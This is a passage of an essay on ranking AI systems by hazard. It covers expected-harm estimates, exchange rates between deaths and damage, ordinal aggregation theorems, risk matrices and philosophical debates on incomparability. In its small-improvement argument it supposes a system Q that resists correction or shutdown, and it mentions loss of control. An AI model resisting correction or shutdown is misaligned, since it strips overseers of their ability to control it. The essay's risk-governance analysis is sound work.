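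Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can write phishing messages as well as an expert. If it can, its messages fool 10 per cent of recipients, and if not, they fool 2 per cent. The overall chance of fooling a recipient is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 4.4 per cent. If new tests raise the chance that the model matches an expert to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to 6.8 per cent, and the network updates every estimate that depends on it, such as how much money victims lose.

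The method can also combine expert opinion with data by treating an opinion as a number of imaginary cases. For example, an expert's estimate of a 10 per cent success rate might count as two successes in 20 attempts. If researchers then observe four successes in 100 real attempts, the combined estimate is 6 out of 120, or 5 per cent. The more real attempts they observe, the less the expert's opinion affects the estimate. For biological attacks, where there are hardly any data, the estimate would stay close to the experts' original one.

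Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, and expect that researchers will at first build fairly small networks for a few important thresholds. Such networks could improve the estimates for B. Comparing B with A would also require a network for biology, and both networks would have to give their results in the same unit.

### Exchange rates between deaths and dollars

The calculation for A and B left out economic damage. Suppose each successful attack also causes $1 billion in damage with A and $55 million with B. A leads to an average of 0.2 successful attacks a year and B to 20, so the expected annual damage is $0.2 billion for A and $1.1 billion for B. A is worse on deaths and B is worse on damage, so neither dominates the other, as with their capability profiles.

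To get a single total, the analyst has to decide how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 40 |
| Expected damage per year | $0.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Total at $10 million per death | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total at $20 million per death | $2.2 billion | $1.9 billion |

B is worse at $10 million per death and A is worse at $20 million. They tie at $15 million.

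Both rates are within the range that existing rules suggest. California's law covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. According to Jackson and colleagues, the developer xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the two parts of each definition are equally bad, California's rate is $20 million per death or serious injury and xAI's is $10 million per death. Neither California nor xAI intended to set an exchange rate, but a regulator using California's definition would rank A and B differently from one using xAI's.

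This disagreement is about values, so more data on attacks would not settle it. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make such judgements implicitly when they decide to release a model. Other people can at least object to an exchange rate if it is explicit. A regulator could also rank only those pairs whose order stays the same at every rate from $10 million to $20 million. If B's expected damage were $0.5 billion, A would be worse throughout this range. With the figures in the table, the regulator would leave A and B unranked, so the result would again be a partial order.

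Even supporters of expected harm do not claim that they can convert everything into a common unit. Caputo and colleagues would like to weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, but describe some benefits as "relatively incommensurable" with those risks. They mention that it is difficult to compare economic growth with lives lost in a terrorist attack.

### When estimates overlap

Even if everyone agrees on a unit, the estimates are uncertain. Suppose that analysts can give only a range of expected deaths for each of three systems:

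| System | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| G | 50 | 200 |
| J | 300 | 5,000 |
| K | 10 | 1,000 |

J is more dangerous than G, because its lowest estimate is above G's highest. K's range overlaps both of theirs, so the analysts cannot say whether K is more or less dangerous than either. This ordering is an interval order, a partial order in which one item ranks above another only if its whole range is above the other's.

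Better data could settle K's place. If they narrowed its range to between 10 and 40, it would rank below both G and J.

An interval order also allows fewer patterns of incomparable systems than dominance does. If J ranks above G, and system L ranks above system M, then J must rank above M or L must rank above G. Dominance does not guarantee this. With two hazards, (2,0) dominates (1,0) and (0,2) dominates (0,1), but (2,0) does not dominate (0,1) and (0,2) does not dominate (1,0). Analysts who convert harms into one unit therefore gain some order, even if their estimates are poor.

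Two estimates can also have overlapping ranges even when analysts know which is larger. In the estimates by Anterola and colleagues, the range for a model that anyone can download overlaps with the range for one that anyone can use online, but the first estimate is always twice the second because both depend on the same uncertain baseline. Analysts should therefore compare two systems under the same assumptions before deciding that they cannot rank them.

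In *SHARP*, Abhishek and colleagues obtained a partial ordering of models from real data. On the worst 5 per cent of prompts, average scores ran from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B on a logarithmic scale. The confidence intervals of some neighbouring models overlapped, so the researchers grouped those models into tiers instead of ranking them.

The choice of average also affected which model ranked higher. Over all prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449), but on the worst 5 per cent it scored better (3.50 against 3.78).

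*SHARP* measures the harmfulness of answers, and Abhishek and colleagues treat its scores as ordinal, so the scores are not estimates of expected harm in the sense used here. An estimate of deaths from real attacks also depends on the number of attackers, their success rate and the severity of each attack, so its range is likely to be much wider.

### Rare and irreversible disasters

Expected-harm totals can depend heavily on probabilities that nobody can check. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. No record of past events could show which probability is right, and a developer has a reason to prefer the lower one.

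Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that none of them estimates the overall risk.

Anterola and colleagues recommend structured expert judgement for biology. In a Delphi study, for example, experts make separate estimates, see the others' answers and reasons, and revise their own. The panel would include specialists in biosecurity, biological weapons and biodefence. A computer would then draw a value from the experts' range for each stage, multiply the values, and repeat this many times to show how uncertain the result is. Others could see where the experts disagreed, but the estimates would still be untested against real attacks.

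Critics can also object that a figure such as $67.9 billion looks more precise than it is. For one input, the chance of completing an attack on a company network, Anterola and colleagues got 0.60 from the simulated attacks and 0.084 from multiplying the chances of completing each step. They leave the sevenfold difference as an open question.

Supporters can answer that a label such as "High" also rests on uncertain evidence but gives no range. Some conclusions also hold across a wide range of baselines. The estimate for a model that anyone can use online is above $1 billion whether the baseline is $100 billion or $1 trillion, although this check keeps all other assumptions fixed.

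Expected harm treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths as equal to 1,000 certain deaths. Many people would consider the first worse, especially if society could not recover from it. Regulators in other fields often deal with this by allowing larger accidents only at lower frequencies. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

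Separate limits for small and large accidents protect better against catastrophe, but they make systems harder to rank. One system may cause more small accidents and another more large ones, so each is worse on one limit. An analyst can still rank the systems by giving extra weight to large disasters, but then has to choose the weight. Caputo and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently estimate well how severe a loss of control over an AI system would be, because the possible outcomes vary so much.

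### Current practice

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found that developers most often use capability thresholds as a stand-in for acceptable risk. Some link these thresholds to general harm scenarios, but this mainly shows that harm is possible and often neglects outside factors that affect how likely it is. The review lists how to tie acceptance criteria to harm as an open problem.

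Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions where uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. Other methods exist, such as testing each option against many possible futures, but researchers have hardly tried them on advanced AI.

They also point out that developers measure added risk against different baselines, including their own earlier models and those of competitors. Suppose a regulator allows each new model to add up to 25 expected deaths a year compared with the one before. Five models in a row could each add 20 and pass, although together they would add 100. A common unit reveals the total only if everyone uses the same baseline, such as a world without generative AI.

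## Can levels for different hazards be combined into one?

A regulator with no reliable unit for harm may still want one overall tier for each system. The regulator then has to derive that tier from the system's grades for each hazard, which put levels in order but do not measure the distance between them. Many rules can turn three grades into one tier, but some of them rely on information the grades do not contain.

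### Testing a conclusion by relabelling

Measurement theorists have a test for this, called meaningfulness. In *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, Marichal and Mesiar (2009) call a statement meaningful if replacing every scale with another acceptable version doesn't change whether the statement is true. For an ordinal scale, any relabelling that keeps the order is acceptable. "A's biology grade is higher than C's" is therefore meaningful, but "A's biology grade is twice C's" is not, because the top level could just as well be labelled 10.

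Comparisons of sums and averages fail too, because renaming the top level can reverse them, as it did for A (2,0,0) and C (1,1,1). The worst-case rule still ranks A above C if a developer relabels the levels for all hazards in the same way, because level 2 stays above level 1. But different experts grade biology and cyber attack with different tests, so one team could change its labels without the others changing theirs. The last column of the table shows what happens if the biology team renames its levels 0, 0.4 and 0.9.

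| | Original labels | Top level becomes 10 on every hazard | Only biology changes, to 0, 0.4 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2,0,0) | (10,0,0) | (0.9,0,0) |
| C | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) | (0.4,1,1) |
| Higher sum | C, by 3 to 2 | A, by 10 to 3 | C, by 2.4 to 0.9 |
| Higher maximum | A, by 2 to 1 | A, by 10 to 1 | C, by 1 to 0.9 |
| Dominance | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The last relabelling describes a possible situation in which serious help with biology does less harm than some help with cyber attack. Few experts would believe that, but their reasons would come from knowledge of epidemics and computer networks that the grades don't contain.

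### Rules for a shared scale

Marichal and Mesiar list the rules that pass the test when all the hazards share one ordinal scale. If the scale has no fixed top or bottom, and raising one of a system's grades never lowers its tier, a rule that passes can combine grades only by taking the higher or the lower of two. With two hazards, this allows four rules: the biology grade, the cyber grade, the higher of the two and the lower of the two. With three hazards, it allows 18 rules, but only three of them treat the hazards alike, and these take the highest, middle or lowest grade.

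One of the other 15 takes the lower of the cyber and autonomy grades, and then the higher of that result and the biology grade. A developer might choose it if they think hacking skill is dangerous only to the extent that a model can act alone. This rule puts A and D in tier 2, C in tier 1, and B, the cyber specialist, in tier 0. So even with a shared scale, the developer still has to decide how the hazards interact.

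### Why one hazard decides when scales are separate

Far fewer rules are possible without a shared scale. Suppose a regulator wants a complete, transitive ranking of systems by their biology and cyber attack levels. The ranking must respect dominance and stay the same if someone relabels either scale separately. Suppose also that evaluators can always add finer grades. The argument then has four steps.

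1. Dominance settles every pair in which the grades differ, except the conflicts, where one system is higher in biology and the other is higher in cyber attack. An example is (2,0) against (1,3).
2. Relabelling can turn any conflict into any other. To turn this one into (9,4) against (5,6), rename biology levels 2 and 1 as 9 and 5, and cyber levels 0 and 3 as 4 and 6. Both changes keep the order, so the verdict must stay the same. Either the system that is higher in biology wins every conflict, or the one that is higher in cyber attack does, or every conflict is a tie.
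3. They cannot all be ties. If they were, (3,1) would tie with (1,2), and (1,2) would tie with (2,0). By transitivity (3,1) would tie with (2,0), which it dominates.
4. One hazard therefore decides every conflict. If it is biology, the regulator must rank by biology and use cyber attack only to break ties.

Marichal and Mesiar credit Kim (1990) with the first proof of a general version, for rules that give each profile a single number that never jumps when the grades change slightly. Marichal and colleagues later proved it without requiring that the number never jump. For any number of hazards on separate scales without fixed ends, the number either depends on a single hazard or is the same for every system. A rule that treats the hazards alike must therefore put every system in the same tier. These theorems also rule out tie-breaking, which the argument above allows, because on a continuous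 scale a single number that respects the order cannot record both a main grade and a tie-breaker.

The result is weaker if the bottom and top levels of each scale stay fixed under any relabelling, because a rule can then treat those levels differently from the others. For example, it could put any system with a top grade in the top tier and rank the rest by their biology grade. Among systems whose grades all fall between the fixed ends, a single hazard still determines the ranking, or the systems tie.

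With only three fixed levels, there is nothing left to relabel, so a regulator can write any table of tiers that respects dominance. Marichal and Mesiar show that only four rules are possible for two hazards on a shared scale without fixed ends, if the result must be a level on that scale, but that for two hazards with three fixed levels there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill in a table with those levels. Many of these tables violate dominance. A regulator who uses a table has to justify each entry with something other than the order of the levels, and has to revise the table whenever someone adds or removes a level.

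### The premise behind the worst-case rule

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model's highest grade on any hazard determined whether the company could release it. That grade measures overall danger only if High in biology is about as severe as High in cyber attack. More generally, this worst-case rule requires a single ranking of all levels across all hazards.

For three hazards with levels 1 and 2 above zero, that means putting six levels in order. Suppose a panel of experts orders them, from least to most severe, as cyber 1, autonomy 1, biology 1, autonomy 2, cyber 2 and biology 2, and numbers them from 1 to 6. The worst-case rule then gives A and D a 6, B a 5 and C a 3. A now ranks above B, although they tied under the original labels. If another panel put cyber 2 above biology 2, B would rank above A. There are 90 possible orders even without ties, and the grades give no basis for choosing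 among them.

Estimates of expected harm could help a panel decide which of two levels is worse. Fairly rough estimates might be enough, because the panel doesn't have to say how much worse.

Economists had a similar problem when ranking societies by their members' welfare. Each person corresponds to a hazard, and the person's welfare corresponds to safety from that hazard. Maximin, which judges a society by its worst-off member, corresponds to the worst-case rule. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen explained that maximin makes sense only if we can say that one person is worse off than another, but we don't need to know by how much.

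Peter Hammond (1976) showed that some standard conditions lead to a refined version of maximin, called leximin, if a gain for a worse-off person outweighs any loss for a better-off person who remains better off. Leximin compares the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off, and so on. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) found that, if levels of welfare are comparable but differences are not, only leximin and its mirror image, which starts with the best-off, satisfy a short list of conditions.

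For hazards, leximin compares the highest grades first, then the second highest, then the lowest. If the three hazards share a scale, it ranks D first, then A and B in a tie, then C. It sorts the 27 possible profiles into ten tiers, where the worst-case rule gives three, and never ties two profiles when one dominates the other. A developer who accepts the worst-case rule has little reason to reject this refinement.

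Hammond's assumption is more controversial for hazards. It implies that A is worse than C however many further hazards C has at level 1. Someone who thinks that many moderate dangers can outweigh one serious danger will reject it, even if everyone agrees on the order of the levels.

### Can people agree on an order of harms?

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue that people can rank harms more reliably than they can give them numbers. Annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and that financial loss is worse than minor inconvenience, but disagree about how much worse each is. *AI Harmonics* cites a report that curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings. If people can rank different kinds of harm this way, they can supply the premise that the worst-case rule needs.

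Vei and colleagues tested their approach on 816 annotations of AI incidents, covering nine categories of harm and nine groups of people and organisations. They ordered the groups by the severity of harm to them, with artists and content creators at the bottom and the general public at the top, and stressed that this order was only illustrative. A category scores higher if more of its harm falls on groups near the top. If the average rank of the affected groups is r and there are M groups, their formula works out as

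score = (r − 0.5) / M.

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. The ranking of the nine categories hardly changed when neighbouring groups in the order were swapped at random, up to five times, with correlations of at least 0.97 between the old and new rankings. Larger changes to the order mattered much more, and over all possible orders of the groups, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86.

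Vei and colleagues correctly point out that changing the general public's severity from 9 to 10 would make no difference, because they replace the values with ranks. But their score averages the ranks, which treats every step as equal, and the ranks depend on which groups are on the list.

Suppose three groups are ranked from 1 at the bottom to 3 at the top. In the first category, all the harm falls on the middle group. In the second, 40 per cent falls on the bottom group and 60 per cent on the top one. The average ranks are 2 and 2.2, so the second category looks worse. If a group that suffers no harm is then added between the bottom and the middle, the averages become 3 and 2.8, and the first category looks worse. This could matter in practice, because two of the nine groups in the real data, investors and "subjects", have few or no incidents in almost every category. Comparing medians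 would avoid the reversal, since the median victim in the second category belongs to the top group with or without the added group.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations already combine ordinal grades in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. A matrix combines grades like "occasional" and "critical" in Khlaaf's example of a biased language model.

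In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Tony Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. A matrix with two rows and two columns shows why. It covers losses of up to $100 million and is divided at a likelihood of 50 per cent and a loss of $50 million. Low likelihood and low loss give a low rating, high likelihood and high loss give a high rating, and the other two cells are medium.

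A hazard with a 45 per cent chance of a $45 million loss gets a low rating, and one with a 5 per cent chance of a $60 million loss gets a medium rating. The expected losses are about $20 million and $3 million, so the matrix ranks them in the wrong order. Only comparisons between a low and a high rating are always right. If hazards are spread evenly over the matrix, these make up one pair in eight.

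*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a risk matrix based on an American military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the second as the greater risk, but the first spills more than 50 pounds a week.

Cox also found that matrices can do worse than random choice when more severe hazards are less likely. This pattern is common for disasters and may well hold for AI. JPT's *Risk management*, which draws on 30 petroleum industry papers that recommend matrices, describes another problem, "centering bias", the tendency of assessors to avoid the ends of a scale.

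Published replies mostly defend matrices as an aid to discussion. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) writes that they help keep workshops on track, present complicated data concisely and make priorities more consistent. He accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. The benefits he lists are good reasons to use a matrix in meetings, but they do not address Cox's point about wrong rankings.

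Cox's criticism also applies in part to dominance between capability profiles, because systems at the same level can differ in capability. Dominance ranks (2,0,0) above (1,0,0), but the second system might be better at hacking even if both are at level 0 for it. The ranking guarantees that one system is more capable on every hazard only if its level is strictly higher on every hazard. With three hazards and three levels, this is true of 27 of the 351 pairs of profiles, or about 8 per cent.

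A risk matrix is meant to approximate a result that an analyst with exact figures could calculate by multiplying likelihood by severity. There is no such formula for combining biology and cyber grades unless someone first supplies a common unit.

### Majority votes and Arrow's theorem

A regulator can avoid the need for a shared scale by ranking one system above another if it is higher on more hazards than it is lower. C ranks above A because it is higher on two hazards, cyber attack and autonomy, and lower on one. It ranks above B by the same margin. The result depends only on the order within each hazard, so relabelling each hazard's levels separately cannot change it.

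The single-hazard result does not apply to majority voting, because majority voting is not always transitive. For example, if profiles list levels for biology, cyber attack and autonomy in that order, (2,1,0) exceeds (1,0,2) on biology and cyber attack, (1,0,2) exceeds (0,2,1) on biology and autonomy, and (0,2,1) exceeds (2,1,0) on cyber attack and autonomy. Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785.

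Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids every such difficulty. His theorem concerns rules that combine the rankings of at least two voters over at least three options. The rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking from any combination of the voters' rankings. If all the voters prefer one option to another, the combined ranking must place that option higher. The order of any two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. The only rules that meet these requirements make one voter a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. With hazards in place of voters, this is close to the single-hazard result. Rodemann and Blocher respond to results of this kind by giving up completeness, which again gives a partial order.

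*Beyond Arrow* instead gives up the requirement that the rule must work for any combination of rankings. It treats the metrics in a benchmark as voters and looks for patterns that prevent cycles. Any one of three is enough, although the first two require an odd number of metrics:

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models fit on a line on which each metric has one favourite, and models become less preferred as they get further from it on either side.
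- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of models splits into two groups such that each metric ranks one whole group above the other. Different metrics may favour different groups.
- **Near-agreement.** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

Rankings can be single-peaked even when different models come first on different metrics. On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and another version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The rankings were still single-peaked when the models were placed on a line with the GPT-4 version that gave the shortest answers in the middle. That version ranked above each of the other two models on two of the three metrics.

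The researchers looked for these patterns in results from HELM, which evaluates language models on several metrics. They used 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics on the 57 subjects in MMLU. At least one pattern held on all 57 subjects in 46.5 per cent of the combinations of model and metric sets. On individual subjects, majority voting gave a transitive ranking 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings.

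The patterns became less common as the researchers added models. The table shows how often the rankings on a single subject were single-peaked, with three metrics.

| Models compared | HELM | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 36.1% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 11.0% |
| 6 | 39.4% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 22.6% | Less than 0.01% |

Adding metrics had a similar effect. Over all the sets of models, the share fell from 77.4 per cent with three metrics to 66.3 per cent with four, 53.6 per cent with five and 39.4 per cent with six. The kind of metric may explain part of this fall. Four of the six metrics measured accuracy with slightly different rules for matching answers, so every set of five or six included running time or answer length. Nearly all the rankings were single-peaked with three accuracy metrics, but only 39.8 per cent were with one accuracy metric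 plus time and length, though majority voting was still transitive in 80.8 per cent of those cases.

Results from OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, were less orderly. The researchers compared seven algorithms on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and running time. None of the rankings was single-peaked and only four were group-separable. Majority voting still gave a transitive ranking on 40 datasets, and one algorithm beat all the others on another 21. For cases without a winner, *Beyond Arrow* recommends a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. An inspector could use the same method to decide which AI systems to examine first.

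Nobody seems to have run these tests on hazard grades, where ties could be a problem. *Beyond Arrow* had to break ties between models with equal scores. It found single-peaked rankings on all 57 subjects in 40.9 per cent of combinations when it broke ties alphabetically, but in about 30 per cent when it broke them at random. Hazard grades with only three levels would produce many more ties than accuracy scores do.

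The larger problem is that a majority vote among hazards is a poor guide to danger. C beats A because it is one level higher on two hazards, even if A's help with biology could kill far more people. The regulator could give biology extra votes, as *Beyond Arrow* suggests for metrics that matter more. A and C tie if biology gets two votes. If it gets three, the regulator is back to letting biology alone decide whenever the biology grades differ.

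## Are some hazards incomparable, or only hard to measure?

Saying that a majority vote wrongly ranks C above A assumes that A really is more dangerous than C. For some pairs of systems, there may be no fact about which is more dangerous. The grades contain too little information to rank A and B, but even someone who knew everything about both systems might be unable to rank them. Philosophers have debated such cases for decades, mostly with examples about careers and artists. An unranked pair has three possible explanations, and each calls for a different kind of classification.

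| Diagnosis | Is one system more dangerous? | Classification that fits |
|---|---|---|
| We lack the facts | Yes, or they tie, but we don't know which | A temporary gap, to be closed with more evidence |
| "More dangerous" is vague | It is neither true nor false that either one is | A band of uncertainty, within which officials may draw a line |
| No ranking exists | No, and they don't tie | A lasting partial order |

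The lack of a common unit does not settle whether two hazards are incomparable or only hard to measure. Two hazards are incommensurable, in the sense used here, if no unit measures both, but they can still be comparable. No unit measures both rigged elections and epidemics, but a rigged vote for a village council is clearly less bad than an epidemic that kills millions. Rabinowicz also notes that things without a common measure might still be represented by lists of numbers, much as a profile represents a system's hazards.

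### The small-improvement argument

Suppose system P gives serious help with biological weapons, and system Q sometimes resists attempts to correct it or shut it down. A panel studies both and judges that neither is more dangerous overall. P's developer then adds a filter that blocks a few more harmful answers. The new version, P+, is slightly safer than P, but the panel still does not judge it safer than Q.

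If P and Q were equally dangerous, anything safer than P would also be safer than Q. Something safer than P was not safer than Q, so the two are not equally dangerous, and the panel has already judged that neither is more dangerous. R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

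One objection is that the panel may be wrong about P and Q. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, responds with cases in which ignorance seems unlikely. A person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea can judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what they could have missed about their own taste. Similarly, a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written may have positive evidence that neither is more talented, not just a lack of evidence that one is.

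These answers are less convincing for AI hazards, because nobody has seen the worst that a system like Q could do, whereas the drinker has tasted both cups. A panel that cannot rank P and Q may simply know too little about them.

Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a judgement about any particular pair. Applied to hazards, it starts with a series of possible versions of P, each expected to kill slightly more people than the one before. The first kills nobody and is safer than Q, and the last kills millions and is more dangerous than Q. Suppose that one more expected death a year is never enough to take P from safer than Q to more dangerous than Q. Then some version in the middle must be neither safer nor more dangerous. It cannot be equal to Q either, because half a death fewer would make it safer than Q and half a death more would make it more dangerous. Those two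 versions differ by only one death, which contradicts the assumption.

People who favor ranking hazards by expected harm can reject the premise. If there is a correct exchange rate between deaths and loss of control, P and Q tie at an exact point, and any change from that point makes one worse than the other. The argument will therefore mainly persuade people who already doubt that such a rate exists.

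Even if the panel knows all the facts, the small-improvement argument does not show whether the hazards are incomparable or the comparison between them is vague. Espinoza (2008) raised this objection in *The small improvement argument*, and Chang later agreed that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness.

### Raz on incomparable values

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz concluded that some options have no ranking. He called two options incommensurable if it is false that either is better and also false that they are equal in value. This discussion calls such options incomparable. His example is a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Raz accepted that language is sometimes too vague to settle a comparison, but he thought vagueness didn't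 explain every case.

He also argued that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. As Chang recounts in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, most people would be indignant if someone suggested they trade a friend for money. Citizens might react the same way to an offer of money for their political freedom. But their indignation is weak evidence that freedom and money cannot be ranked, because people who think freedom is far more valuable than money would be just as indignant.

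The main reply to the career example is that Raz infers "not comparable" too quickly from "not better, worse or equal". Chang and John Broome challenge this inference in different ways.

### Chang on parity

Chang agrees that the three usual relations can all fail to hold, but argues that two things may then be related in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang claims that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. She applies this claim to each step back up the series and concludes that Mozart must also be comparable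 with Michelangelo.

The same argument works for P and Q if Q's developer could make Q safer in small steps until it was clearly safer than P. Retracing those steps shows that P is comparable with the original Q, even though neither is more dangerous and they are not equally dangerous.

On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, one option is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it. Two options are on a par if people may rationally prefer either. Two regulators could then rank P and Q in opposite ways without either making a mistake. A partial order would still show the pair as unranked, because it has no separate symbol for parity.

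Chang limits her claim about small changes to cases where people can weigh one consideration against another. The claim fails for a rule like dominance. If profiles list the biology grade first and the cyber attack grade second, (2,1) and (1,2) are incomparable, but raising the biology grade of (1,2) by one level gives (2,2), which dominates (2,1). So her argument does not show that every pair that dominance leaves unranked is on a par. It applies to P and Q only if people can weigh help with weapons against loss of control.

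*On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which two things are on a par if each is better than the other in some respects. A and B would then be on a par whatever the facts about deaths. But Mozart and Talentlessi would also be on a par if Talentlessi were the better sculptor, although Mozart is clearly more creative. The definition covers any conflict between respects, whether or not one side outweighs the other.

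The most serious objection to Chang's argument is that it resembles the ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's argument similarly depends on the vagueness of "comparable".

Chang expected this objection and proposed a test. Suppose someone has to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is borderline. The sorter can toss a coin to place him, and another sorter who places him differently doesn't really disagree with the first. A coin toss would not settle whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, because people can still give reasons on both sides. Questions about danger can be of either type. Officials could settle by convention whether damage to crops counts as a biological hazard, but they would want reasons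 for ranking P above Q.

If P and Q are on a par, a band of uncertainty also misrepresents them. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang proves that parity is incompatible with representing each thing's value as an interval, as analysts do when estimates of expected harm overlap.

### Broome on vagueness

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argues that vagueness explains the unranked pairs. He compares one fixed option with a series of options that vary by degrees. For example, a government might compare preserving a rainforest with developing it, with economic benefits ranging from minute to enormous. The better option is clear when the benefits are minute or enormous, and the dispute is about the cases in between.

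Take the series of versions of P again, and compare each with Q. Suppose that for versions in the middle, it is false that either system is more dangerous. This zone would presumably have blurred edges. Near the upper edge there would be a version of P for which "Q is more dangerous" is false but "P is more dangerous" is neither true nor false. Broome argues that this version of P must be more dangerous than Q, because P has a stronger claim to the description. He calls the principle behind this inference the "collapsing principle".

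Broome supports the principle with the example of Canberra, which names each new suburb after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose the two candidates are Exe and Wye. It would be false to call Wye the greater Australian, but calling Exe the greater would not be false. The suburb should obviously be named after Exe, and Broome thinks this would not be obvious unless Exe were greater.

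If Broome is right, an incomparable zone must have sharp edges. P might be more dangerous than Q at 412 expected deaths a year but not at 411, although nobody could ever find that boundary. Broome thinks this is implausible and concludes that in the middle zone it is neither true nor false that P is more dangerous than Q.

Carlson (2004) replies in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* that the collapsing principle is doubtful, and other philosophers have offered counterexamples. Broome's own account also draws a sharp boundary between the versions for which "P is more dangerous" is true and those for which it is not. He admits that this is paradoxical but thinks the alternative is worse. The vagueness diagnosis can still be defended without the principle. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these cases.

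Broome's account also fits the exchange rates between deaths and dollars. In the earlier example, the order of A and B depended on the rate, and they tied at $15 million per death. Each rate is one way to make "more dangerous" precise. According to the most widely held theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its terms precise. On this theory, it is true that either A is worse, B is worse, or they tie, but none of these three statements is true by itself.

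A regulator who ranks only the pairs whose order is the same at every rate therefore gets a partial order without any pair being incomparable in Raz's sense. The reason the other pairs are unranked still affects how a rate may be chosen. If Broome is right, officials can agree on $15 million by convention, but if A and B pass Chang's test, they need reasons for choosing that rate over another.

### Which hazards might have no ranking?

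Chang insists that every comparison must state the respect in which things are being compared, such as creativity or talent. Doing so removes some apparent incomparability between hazards, including in many comparisons of deliberate misuse with accidents. A death in an attack and a death in an accident are the same loss to the victim, but people may consider the attack worse because somebody did wrong. A regulator can compare the two directly by harm, which is a separate question from blame. The harm from attacks is still hard to estimate, because attackers adapt to defences, which makes past attacks a poor guide to future ones.

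**Reversible and irreversible harms** can also be partially ranked, since a permanent harm is worse than a temporary one that is otherwise the same. Size and permanence conflict when the temporary harm is larger. For example, a month of severe cyber attacks might do more damage this year than a mild new disease that never goes away, but over enough years the disease would cause more suffering. Their ranking depends largely on how much weight to give the future, which people may be able to settle only roughly.

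Broome argues that people can sometimes weigh one person's well-being against another's, which many economists of the 1930s believed was impossible. If it were impossible, harms to **different victims** would often be incomparable. Broome imagines a piece of good fortune that could go either to someone who would hardly notice it or to someone it would lift out of severe poverty. The second outcome is clearly better. He attributes the harder cases to imprecise weights.

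Deaths and losses of liberty or control are the hazards most likely to be truly incomparable with each other. People can still compare extreme cases, and they sometimes compare moderate losses too. A government that imposes a quarantine, for example, restricts people's movement to save lives, and critics can argue that it went too far or not far enough. Quarantines are a weaker guide to judging a permanent loss of control over AI systems, because people could no longer reconsider the decision and no society has been through anything similar.

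Views on whether P and Q can be ranked may also depend on moral theory. Someone who thinks freedom matters only for its effects on well-being will expect a ranking, while someone who thinks rights cannot be traded against welfare may not. In *Incommensurability and moral value*, Reiff argues that people are free to accept or reject incommensurability, depending on the conception of morality they want to adopt. If Reiff is right, better forecasts would not settle the question. For now, forecasts of a loss of control are so poor that ignorance alone could explain why a panel cannot rank P and Q.

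If two outcomes within one hazard are incomparable, dominance must require a profile to be at least as high as its rival on every hazard. Hedden shows that requiring only that it be nowhere lower can produce cycles, in which X is worse than Y, Y is worse than Z and Z is worse than X.

### Experiments in ranking unlike risks

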